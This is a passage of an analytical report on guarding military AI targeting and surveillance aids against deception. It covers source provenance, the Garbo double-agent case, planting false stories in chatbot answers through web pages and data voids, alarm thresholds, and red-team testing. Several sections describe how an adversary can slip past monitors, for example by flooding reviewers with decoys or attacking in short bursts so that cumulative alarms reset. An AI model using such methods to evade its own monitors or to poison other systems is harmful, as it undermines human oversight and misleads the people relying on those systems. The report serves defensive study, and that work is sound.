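Provenance is the record of where information came from and what people or software have done to it since. For each claim, a monitor can record who first observed the event, how they observed it, who passed the report on and what software translated or summarised it. If three news articles rely on the same Telegram post, the monitor can then treat them as having one origin and multiply by five once in the calculation instead of three times.

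The record must remain available after the model summarizes the text. Ordinary software should attach it to each passage, because a model's own citations can be wrong. A Washington University in St. Louis study, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

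Websites and social media accounts often hide where they got a story, so a monitor must look for signs of a common origin. Shared wording is the easiest sign to find, but a language model can now reword a story a hundred times for almost nothing. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Suppose one honest witness in 1,000 would report the same wrong unit number for the battery. Two independent witnesses would both make that mistake once in a million cases, while a witness and someone copying them would both make it once in 1,000. The shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1,000. Shared correct details are much weaker evidence, because independent witnesses of a real event would also agree on them.

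Links, ownership and timing can also reveal a common origin. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that only republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. A monitor that counted each site as a separate source could find about 150 confirmations of a story that one person invented.

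A single deception can produce several honest reports from unconnected sources. Before the war with Iran, the United States parked warplanes in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israel prepared its own jets at a northern base, according to a senior Israeli defence official in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026). A satellite image of those planes, a spotter's report and a local resident's account could all have been accurate. A provenance record would show three origins, even though one deception would have produced all three. A monitor therefore also has to consider how many separate things the enemy would have had to fake.

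### Britain's German spies

During the Second World War, German military intelligence, the Abwehr, compared reports from its agents in Britain and found that they tended to agree. MI5, the British security service, controlled almost all of these agents. It had caught many of them on arrival and persuaded them to change sides, while others had volunteered. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee decided what the agents could tell the Germans. Its chairman, John Masterman, later wrote that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

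The most important agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo. He began by sending the Abwehr invented reports from Lisbon while pretending to be in Britain. In one, he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, a mistake that anyone who knew Scotland might have noticed. MI5 brought him to London in 1942, and he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. They mixed lies with true information that was harmless or came too late. For example, a letter warning of the Allied landings in North Africa was postmarked before the landings but reached the Germans afterwards.

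In 1944 the Allies used these agents to hide their plans to invade Normandy. They wanted Germany to expect the main invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England, and to treat any landing in Normandy as a diversion. They invented an army group in south-east England under the American general George Patton. Radio operators simulated its radio traffic, and workers put dummy landing craft in rivers and harbours. Garbo's network reported troops in the area, as did Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer codenamed Brutus, who claimed to have a post at Patton's headquarters.

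German analysts could check Garbo's reports against Brutus's, and both against intercepted radio traffic. All three agreed because they followed a single Allied plan, so by the earlier calculation Germany was counting one source three times.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's army group was still in England. The message reached Hitler's headquarters. The high command halted an armoured division on its way to Normandy, and much of the German army around Calais stayed there for about seven weeks. Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross, but it is hard to say how much of this he caused, because Hitler and many of his commanders already expected an attack at Calais.

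Several checks could have exposed the deception:

- **Photographs from the air.** These were the Abwehr's best chance of an independent channel, but few German aircraft got through British defences, and the Allies had built the dummies with aerial cameras in mind.
- **Meeting the sub-agents.** Nobody in the Abwehr had met any of Garbo's 27 helpers, so their existence rested on his word.
- **Scoring past reports.** Garbo was often right about things that were minor or no longer useful. A score that counted only important information that arrived in time would have rated him much lower.
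- **Warning signals.** An agent could agree on a signal that meant the enemy had captured her. Nathalie Sergueiew, codenamed Treasure, had such a signal and told MI5 about it only in May 1944, but she never used it.

A warning signal works only if someone acts on it. In the occupied Netherlands, a captured radio operator working for Britain left out his agreed security check to show that the Germans controlled him. His handlers in London overlooked the omission and kept sending agents, and the Germans captured around 50.

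The British also knew whether the Germans believed them. Codebreakers were reading the Abwehr's hand ciphers by the end of 1940 and its Enigma machine traffic a year later. They could see which reports the agents' handlers sent on to Berlin and which agents Berlin trusted. Around the start of June 1944, the Allies decrypted a message from Japan's ambassador in Berlin, Hiroshi Oshima, about a recent conversation with Hitler. Hitler thought the Allies had about 80 divisions in Britain, when the true number was closer to 50. He expected the main attack across the Strait of Dover after diversions elsewhere.

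This feedback let the deceivers drop stories that had failed and add detail to those that were working. An opponent today normally can't read a classified aid's summaries, but he can question public chatbots. If the aid uses a similar model and searches the same websites, he can test his false stories on a chatbot first.

### Planted stories in chatbots' answers

Getting a false story into a chatbot's answers takes little effort if nobody has written anything to contradict it. A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, according to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching the web, not through training as the title implies, since training a model takes much longer.

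The evidence on political claims is mixed. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network; The Decoder lists the chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, is partly a reply to that test. The British think tank Demos studied claims from one sanctioned Russian influence operation, and its lead researcher summarises the results in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026). NPR and NewsGuard collected the most recent chatbot answers in July 2026, using stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

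| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 stories, ten chatbots | About 33% of answers repeated the false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the false claim |
| Demos | Five models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the operation's aim, and 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions, six chatbots | About 75% corrected the false claim |

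Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list, for using obscure questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own set included five of NewsGuard's questions, but also three about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, which should be easier for a chatbot to answer correctly.

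More usefully, Alyukov and colleagues found that the few answers citing Pravda sites, 34 of 416, almost all responded to narrow questions that reputable sources had not covered. They call these gaps data voids. Four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim, and about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The researchers conclude that missing information explains the failures better than deliberate manipulation does, but acknowledge that somebody could create a data void on purpose.

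That possibility matters more to an army than to most chatbot users. If an enemy invents a sighting of a battery in a village last night, reputable outlets are unlikely to have written about it, so the false report also creates the void that it fills. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* cites leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. They describe a plan to build Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. The documents are good evidence that the firm intended to do this, but not that the plan worked.

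*Haversack of RAG*, a hostile flyingpenguin blog post about the Demos study, objects that the researchers wrote leading questions and never tested whether the models had found the claims online or remembered them from training. The difference matters for monitoring because a filter on retrieved pages cannot remove a false claim that the model has already learned. The post also says that a web-page setting Demos treated as a sign of deliberate targeting comes from a standard WordPress plugin and appears on Demos's own site.

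NPR published its method in more detail. Half its questions were neutral and half assumed that the false event had happened. An answer counted as a success only if it opened with a direct correction, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the failed answers still gave useful context. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This fits the idea that bad sources cause bad answers, but obscure questions could also produce both state-aligned sources and failed answers.

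These tests probably overstate how well models would handle a new military deception. Most of the claims were already known to be false, and a chatbot could often find a fact-check online.

### Checking the claim or checking its origin

A content check compares a claim with information the monitor already has. It works well against old lies and impossible details, such as a battery that is in two places at once. When a claim is new, the monitor has little to compare it with, and the check can reject a report for being surprising. In June 1944, a true report that Normandy was the main invasion would have contradicted what German commanders expected, while Garbo's false report fitted their expectations.

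An origin check can work on a new claim because the monitor doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. Rewriting a story changes its wording but not who first told it. But Garbo's messages would have passed a check that looked only for the right agent and the right cipher. A digital signature can likewise show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender is honest or acting freely. Rejecting every report from a distrusted source would also lose true information, because state media are sometimes the first to report a real event.

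Origin checks do slow deception. A language model can produce a convincing report in seconds, whereas MI5 spent years giving the Germans true information to build up its agents' reputations. A builder can use this by having the aid count all reports with an unknown or shared origin as one. In the village example, those reports could then raise the probability that the battery is there to at most 21%, however many websites repeated the story. To go higher, the aid would need evidence that can't be faked just by writing text, such as a radar image of the village. The enemy could fake that too, but would have to build a dummy battery and get it there before the image was taken.

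## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

Checks on images, tracks and text all measure how suspicious an input is. Someone still has to decide how much suspicion justifies an alarm and what people should do when they get one. Both decisions depend on how common manipulation is, how many people can review alarms, and how much harm mistakes and delays cause.

### One day of 1,000 nominations

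The figures in this example are invented. An aid makes 1,000 target nominations in a day, roughly Maven's pace at the start of the war with Iran. The enemy has manipulated 20 of them, a base rate of 2%. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 16 of the manipulated nominations and 49 of the 980 unmanipulated ones. Reviewers receive 65 alarms, about one in four of them true, and the monitor misses four manipulated nominations.

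Most of the alarms are false because honest nominations are much more common than manipulated ones. If the enemy had manipulated 200 nominations instead of 20, the same monitor would have raised 160 true alarms and 40 false ones.

Now suppose the enemy studies the monitor and improves his decoys until it detects only 20% of them:

| | Alarms | True alarms | Manipulated nominations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
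| No manipulation | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection rate 80% | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| Detection rate 20% | 53 | 4 | 16 |

Chance moves the daily count by about seven either way, so nobody could tell the third day from the first by counting alarms. A commander who saw the count fall from 65 to 53 might think the enemy was giving up, even though four times as many decoys were getting through. A low alarm count is therefore no evidence of safety. On the third day, 1.7% of the nominations without an alarm are manipulated, hardly better than the 2% there would be with no monitor.

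Reviewers can learn more by also checking some nominations that raised no alarm. If they checked 50 of these at random on the third day, and could recognise decoys, they would have a nearly 60% chance of finding at least one decoy.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day and need half an hour per alarm. They can handle 80 alarms a day, which is enough for the original 65. The enemy then sets out 200 harmless decoys, such as scrapped trucks painted with strange patterns. The aid nominates each one as a target, and the monitor flags it. The reviewers now have 265 alarms and leave 185 unread.

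If the reviewers choose alarms at random, they read about five of the 16 true ones. The other 11 or so go unread and the monitor missed four decoys, so about 15 of the 20 manipulated nominations escape review. The share caught has fallen from 80% to about 24%, although the enemy's decoys are no better and the monitor works as before.

Reading the highest scores first would make this worse, because the enemy can make a scrapped truck look as strange as he likes. Reviewers would do better to start with the nominations where a mistake would do the most harm. They could also group similar alarms and check a sample from each group. But if they checked 20 of the 200 painted trucks and found none that mattered, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in seven of the 200 did. An enemy who noticed the sampling could paint the same pattern on a few real launchers.

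Someone also has to decide in advance what happens to nominations whose alarms no one has read. If the software treats them as cleared, about 11 manipulated nominations go to the commander. If it holds them, about 34 unmanipulated nominations are also delayed, and some of those targets may leave in the meantime.

### What a wrong strike, a missed threat and a delay cost

Wolf (2025) describes the basic trade-off in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. If operators take longer over each proposed target, they process fewer targets. If an army demands stronger evidence to avoid hitting civilians, more real targets go undetected.

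A builder can express this trade-off as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a nomination is manipulated, given its score. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong strike, *D* the cost of the delay while someone checks, *T* the cost of letting a real threat escape, and *q* the chance that it escapes during the check. If checks always give the right answer, the monitor should raise an alarm when

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × (*D* + *q* × *T*).

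Suppose *W* is 100, *D* is 1 and *T* is 40. A building cannot escape, so *q* is 0 and an alarm is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1%. For a launcher with a 10% chance of leaving, *p* must exceed about 5%, and for one with a 50% chance, it must exceed about 17%.

The next table applies this to the 1,000 nominations, assuming that the monitor's scores follow bell curves. Each cost column is calculated as if all the nominations were of one kind.

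| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Daily cost: buildings | Daily cost: launchers, 10% leave | Daily cost: launchers, 50% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 880 | 920 | 1,080 |
| 5% | 80% | 450 | 650 | 1,430 |
| 20% | 95% | 300 | 1,080 | 4,220 |

The same monitor should therefore raise alarms much more readily on buildings than on launchers that are about to move. But a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 215 alarms a day, and the five reviewers can read only 80. An army that wanted this protection would need more reviewers or fewer nominations.

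The costs are the hardest part to estimate. Wasting a missile on a plywood decoy and hitting a family are both wrong strikes, but a single value for *W* doesn't distinguish between them. Commanders and their lawyers should set these values, because a software supplier has no authority to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The enemy also influences *p* by choosing how many decoys to use. A threshold based on a 2% base rate will be too high if the enemy raises that rate to 10%.

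The choice also differs between types of aid:

- **Navigation.** The monitor may test a position every second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the crew 180 times an hour. The rate per test has to be tiny. A missed alarm costs most near rocks or a runway.
- **Surveillance.** An alarm may do no more than change the order in which analysts look at images, and a later flight can correct a mistake. A low threshold is affordable as long as the alarms don't interrupt anyone.
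- **Targeting.** Nobody can undo a strike, so the threshold should be low wherever there is time to check. In air defence there may be only seconds, and holding fire on a real missile can be as deadly as firing on a friendly aircraft.

### Judging one input or adding up many

A monitor can judge each input separately or keep a running total, called a cumulative sum, like the one that protected the water tank. The table gives textbook figures for the average number of readings before each monitor raises an alarm, assuming errors follow a bell curve. The first monitor raises an alarm when a single error exceeds 3.07 standard deviations. The second keeps a separate total for errors in each direction, subtracts half a standard deviation at each reading, and raises an alarm when either total exceeds five standard deviations.

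| Steady bias in each reading | Single readings | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 190 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 52 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 2.0 |

For the same number of false alarms, the cumulative sum detects a small bias about five times faster and a large one slightly more slowly. A builder can run both tests by splitting the allowed false alarms between them.

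A cumulative sum also works on the daily alarm counts in the earlier example. Without manipulation, the monitor raises about 50 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of seven. A rise to 65 is about two standard deviations, and a cumulative sum would detect it in about four days. A rise to 53 is less than half a standard deviation and would take more than five weeks to detect, during which about 600 manipulated nominations would pass. This estimate assumes a stable false-alarm rate. If bad weather raised the rate from 5% to 5.3%, the monitor would produce 53 alarms a day without any manipulation.

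A cumulative sum can show that a deception campaign is under way, but not which nominations are false. An alarm from it is therefore a reason to change how the whole system operates, while an alarm on a single input is a reason to delay one strike. An enemy who understands the method can attack in short bursts and wait between bursts for the total to fall back to zero.

### Five responses to an alarm

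The responses to an alarm range from a note on a screen to switching the aid off. The enemy can exploit each of them:

| Response | Cost to the defender | How the enemy could profit from triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the input and carry on | A reviewer's attention | Repeated false flags teach people to ignore the real ones |
| Seek a second source | Minutes or hours, and the use of another sensor | He draws drones away from what he is hiding, or makes scouts reveal themselves |
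| Abstain on that input | No answer where the commander may need one | He makes real launchers look suspicious so that they survive |
| Fall back to a simpler system | Lower speed or accuracy on every input | He forces a switch to a system that he can fool more easily |
| Stop | The whole capability | He disables the aid without destroying anything |

The more a response disrupts operations, the more evidence it should require. One odd image may justify a flag, but if one odd image could shut down the aid, the enemy could shut it down at will. Before stopping the aid, an operator might require both a cumulative alarm and confirmation from a sensor that the enemy cannot easily reach. Waiting for both gives a patient enemy more time, so the wait needs a limit. If confirmation has not arrived within an hour of the alarm, for instance, the aid could continue to be used for surveillance but stop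 nominating targets. An adversary can always force the aid to abstain on some inputs, so commanders also need a plan for handling them.

A fallback is useful only if it doesn't depend on the input that caused the alarm. Suppose spoofing defeats an aircraft's main navigation system on 2% of flights, and the fallback fails on 5% for unrelated reasons. Both fail together on 0.1% of flights. If the fallback uses the same satellite signal, spoofing defeats both systems, and they fail together on at least 2% of flights, or twenty times as many.

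The input a fallback shares with the system it replaces is not always obvious. A spoofed aircraft's inertial system may already be contaminated, and a radio may take its time from the same satellites. In targeting, the shared input can be stored data. If an alarm about the school in Minab had sent planners back to a manual target list, that list could have come from the same database and might have contained the same outdated entry. A builder should therefore trace everything a fallback uses, including its clock, maps and saved records. If contamination may have begun before the alarm, the fallback also needs an earlier saved state.

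### Do people follow the machine's advice?

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Researchers describe both a tendency to rely on machines too much (automation bias) and a tendency to reject their advice even when it is good (algorithm aversion).

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was attributed to an AI or a human analyst and was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

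In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These figures adjust for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Among civilians, the description made almost no difference.

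Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates the groups' distrust. They say the count covers advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 that the design would produce if the count included all AI advice in the easier rounds. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the cadet's first answer was already correct.

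The experiment did not test what people do when a machine fails to warn them, as would happen if an enemy had learned to evade the monitor. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be least likely to question the absence of an alarm when the monitor has been right for months.

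The largest recent military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the aid than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

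Willingness to approve a strike is also different from skill at spotting a false target. Even false details can make people trust an aid more. If an enemy has planted the evidence behind a nomination, an explanation that repeats that evidence could make the deception more convincing. An explanation would be safer if it also showed what the aid had not checked, such as the date of the last independent image.

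Both experiments asked people to make hypothetical decisions, and neither tested crews who were exhausted after weeks of war and under pressure from a commander to produce more targets.

### What Patriot crews did in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In late March a battery destroyed a British Tornado after the system misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. Both cases show what happens when crews with little time receive a wrong identification, and neither involved any known deception.

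In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so only about one flight in 20,000 ended in a fatal misidentification. Only nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, concluded that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even very unlikely failures could lead to such shootdowns. The low base rate has the same effect here as it does with the 1,000 nominations, but here a false alarm meant the loss of an aircraft.

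The crews had a second source, the transponders that military aircraft carry to identify themselves as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. The Defense Science Board found that this system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If friendly transponders often fail, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules (Aerospace Daily & Defense Report).

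According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery in the F/A-18 case reported a missile to its coordination centre, which also labelled the track as a missile. The report does not show that the centre had independent evidence. The Defense Science Board found that links between air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traced the crews' behaviour to decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training did not cover this. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years,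 and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

A crew can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. General advice to trust the machine more or to trust it less would have helped in only one of the two cases. The crews needed to know when the machine was likely to be wrong.

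The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic mode that the crews had used. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, reached a similar division of labour in simulations where the incoming threat determined how much time was available. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, and the software made them in the high-stress one. An enemy could exploit such a switch by sending a wave of cheap drones to push the defence into automatic mode while friendly aircraft were still in the air.

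### The duty to verify a target

The law of war limits how far an army can trade accuracy for speed. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

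States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Wolf also argues that the duty to take feasible precautions covers every stage of using a decision aid, including choosing the method and the features that mark someone or something as a target. By this reasoning, setting a monitor's threshold is partly a legal decision, because the threshold determines which doubtful nominations anyone examines.

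Critics doubt that armies can meet this duty at the pace of operations in 2026. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran risked overwhelming the practical capacity to verify targets. They note that a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey reply that this does not show the results were accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. In September, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control (Oliverio,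 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

The armed forces reply that people still make the decisions. Admiral Cooper has said so about Iran, and the Israeli military says that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions (The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). Reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to approve a target are disputed, and Kahn and colleagues consider them probably wrong. But having a person decide does not show how much that person can check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a 20-person team using Maven did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003, which is much more efficient but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

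The average time per target is a poor guide to whether anyone verified the targets. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that 1,000 strikes a day leave about 70 seconds per decision. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds, and both figures assume that one team handles every target in turn. Several teams could work in parallel, and planners may have studied some of the targets for months before the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the same panel that he believed people would have checked every site, but questioned how much time they had. He also worried that pressure for more targets could lead to rubber-stamping.

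Minab is a strong case for the critics because the building could not move. Shanahan assumes it was a deliberate target from an existing list, in which case a check would have required little more than an analyst's time. Journalists later identified the building as a school from open sources, which suggests verification was feasible (Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*). A launcher about to drive away is a harder case because a delay could let it escape.

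Better monitors could make the duty stricter. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes more precautions possible, it can raise the standard for judging an attack. A commander whose monitor had flagged a building the day before a strike would find it hard to argue that checking the building was not feasible, even if the alarm was one of 185 that nobody had time to read.

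## Testing the monitor against an opponent who adapts

A commander can reasonably rely on a monitor, or be blamed for ignoring one, only if somebody has measured how well it works against people trying to beat it. Ordinary software testing doesn't measure this, because the developers choose the test cases and nobody changes them in response to the results. A realistic test needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy.

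### Setting up the test

A buyer could organise the test like this:

1. Before the first trial, the buyer writes down the monitor's promise, the number of trials and what will count as a miss.
2. A red team that doesn't answer to the developers receives the monitor's design, its alarm threshold and a working copy to practise on.
3. The red team attacks, studies the results and attacks again, for several rounds.
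4. A separate group prepares types of manipulation that the developers have never seen.
5. The final trials take place outdoors, at realistic distances and in ordinary bad weather, with many unmanipulated inputs among the manipulated ones.

The first step stops people from adjusting the rules to fit the results. Suppose smoke ruins 30 of 300 trials and the monitor catches the manipulation in the other 270. If the evaluators drop the ruined trials, they will measure a miss rate of zero. But if the red team made the smoke, those 30 trials may be successful attacks, and the miss rate could be 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the general point that results from usable trials may not hold for all attempts if the attacker can affect which trials are usable.

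The red team gets inside knowledge because a real enemy may acquire it. A second team could attack without that knowledge. Comparing the two teams' results would show how much the monitor's performance depends on secrecy.

Testing needs several rounds because the red team's first attack is rarely its best. If the detection rate is 95% in the first round, 70% in the second and about 45% in each of the next three, the useful figure is 45%. If the rate is still falling when the money runs out, the evaluators know only that a determined enemy could push it lower. Developers may repair the monitor between rounds, but the earlier results then describe an older version, so the red team should always get to attack the final one.

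Evaluators also have to allow for luck. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of decoys regardless of their design, and the red team tries 20 designs ten times each. There is a 77% chance that at least one design will get through three or more times, an apparent success rate of at least 30%. The red team should repeat its best attack in fresh trials before anyone reports its success rate.

The fourth step matters because a monitor tested only on familiar decoys can fail on new ones, just as the American Sidewinder missile failed against Soviet flares. A type of attack held back for testing can surprise developers only once, because they can prepare for it after they have seen it.

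### What 300 trials can show

If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it has no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to have none. If there are no misses in 300 trials, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

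| Trials | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent, so 300 frames of one dummy launcher count as little more than one trial.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the red team divides 300 trials equally among 20 types of attack, each type gets 15 trials. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for any one type is 18%, and an enemy can choose the type that works best. Performance against unknown types is even less certain. If a monitor catches all of ten held-back types, up to 26% of all types could still defeat it, and that figure holds only if the ten are a random sample of what the enemy might invent.

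Some performance requirements take too long to test directly. The launcher monitor described earlier should have at least a 94% probability of raising an alarm within four days of a decoy campaign's start. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take 49 red-team campaigns without a miss, or 196 days. A monitor with a true detection rate of 94.5% would meet the requirement but would have only a 6% chance of detecting all 49 in time. The launcher monitor should also raise only one false alarm in five years, and confirming that would take about 15 years without one.

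Evaluators can instead test the monitor's parts separately. They can show its second sensor 300 known objects, count the mistakes, and calculate the whole monitor's performance from the results. This takes days instead of years, but it relies on assumptions, such as that the enemy can't predict which strike sites the sensor will inspect. The red team should attack those assumptions too.

Detecting a small change in a failure rate that is already high takes far more trials. Singh calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 46% from one of 45% takes about 23,000 trials on average, with strict limits on both false positives and false negatives.

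### What American test programmes have done

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* page describes existing defences as effective only against particular attacks. The programme aimed for broader defences and for tests based on realistic scenarios. Its researchers released several tools, including a dataset for studying printed adversarial patches in the physical world and practice defences, called "test dummies", that each represent a common approach.

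The main testing tool is Armory, a virtual platform on which researchers can try a defence against known attacks and then alter the scenario, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA has handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Testing against known attacks is a good first step, because a monitor that fails against published methods isn't ready for anything harder, but a red team is still needed to invent new attacks.

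DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with the gap between the laboratory and the field. According to DARPA's description of the programme, researchers typically test attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and the operational risks "remain largely unknown". Neither the attacks nor the defences, then, have a measured record in the field. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in 2025 that no well-developed capability existed to assess AI systems already in use on the battlefield (DARPA).

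DARPA's SABER program aims to build a model red team for this work. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA explains that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, so that DARPA can see how much access matters. When a bidder asked whether fooling a single sensor would be enough, given that the test vehicles carry cameras alongside lidar or thermal sensors, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. Such a test can show whether a second sensor is an independent channel.

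The Navy has gone furthest in letting attackers adapt during a test. In September 2023 its laboratory in Crane, Indiana, NSWC Crane, held the first Robust AI Test Event at a military training centre. *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event* (Gray, 2023) describes four days in which a blue team used AI to track intruders at an imaginary company's headquarters while a red team tried to stop it. A purple team watched both and measured the results. Students ran person detectors with and without interference and collected data on how the detectors failed.

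The teams got immediate feedback, built new attacks and used them during the event. Tim Kelley, one of the organisers, said many weaknesses stay hidden until deployment because systems are "tested using the assumptions of the development team". A student who took part said the event had exposed inadequacies that the models' training had not accounted for. Gray works for the laboratory and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the article is better evidence that such a test is practical than of how well any system did.

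NSWC Crane held a second event in October 2024 (NAVSEA). In March 2025 the Navy invited companies and universities to apply for a third, again with red and blue teams, according to Intelligence Community News' *Navy posts RAITE 2025 RFI*.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

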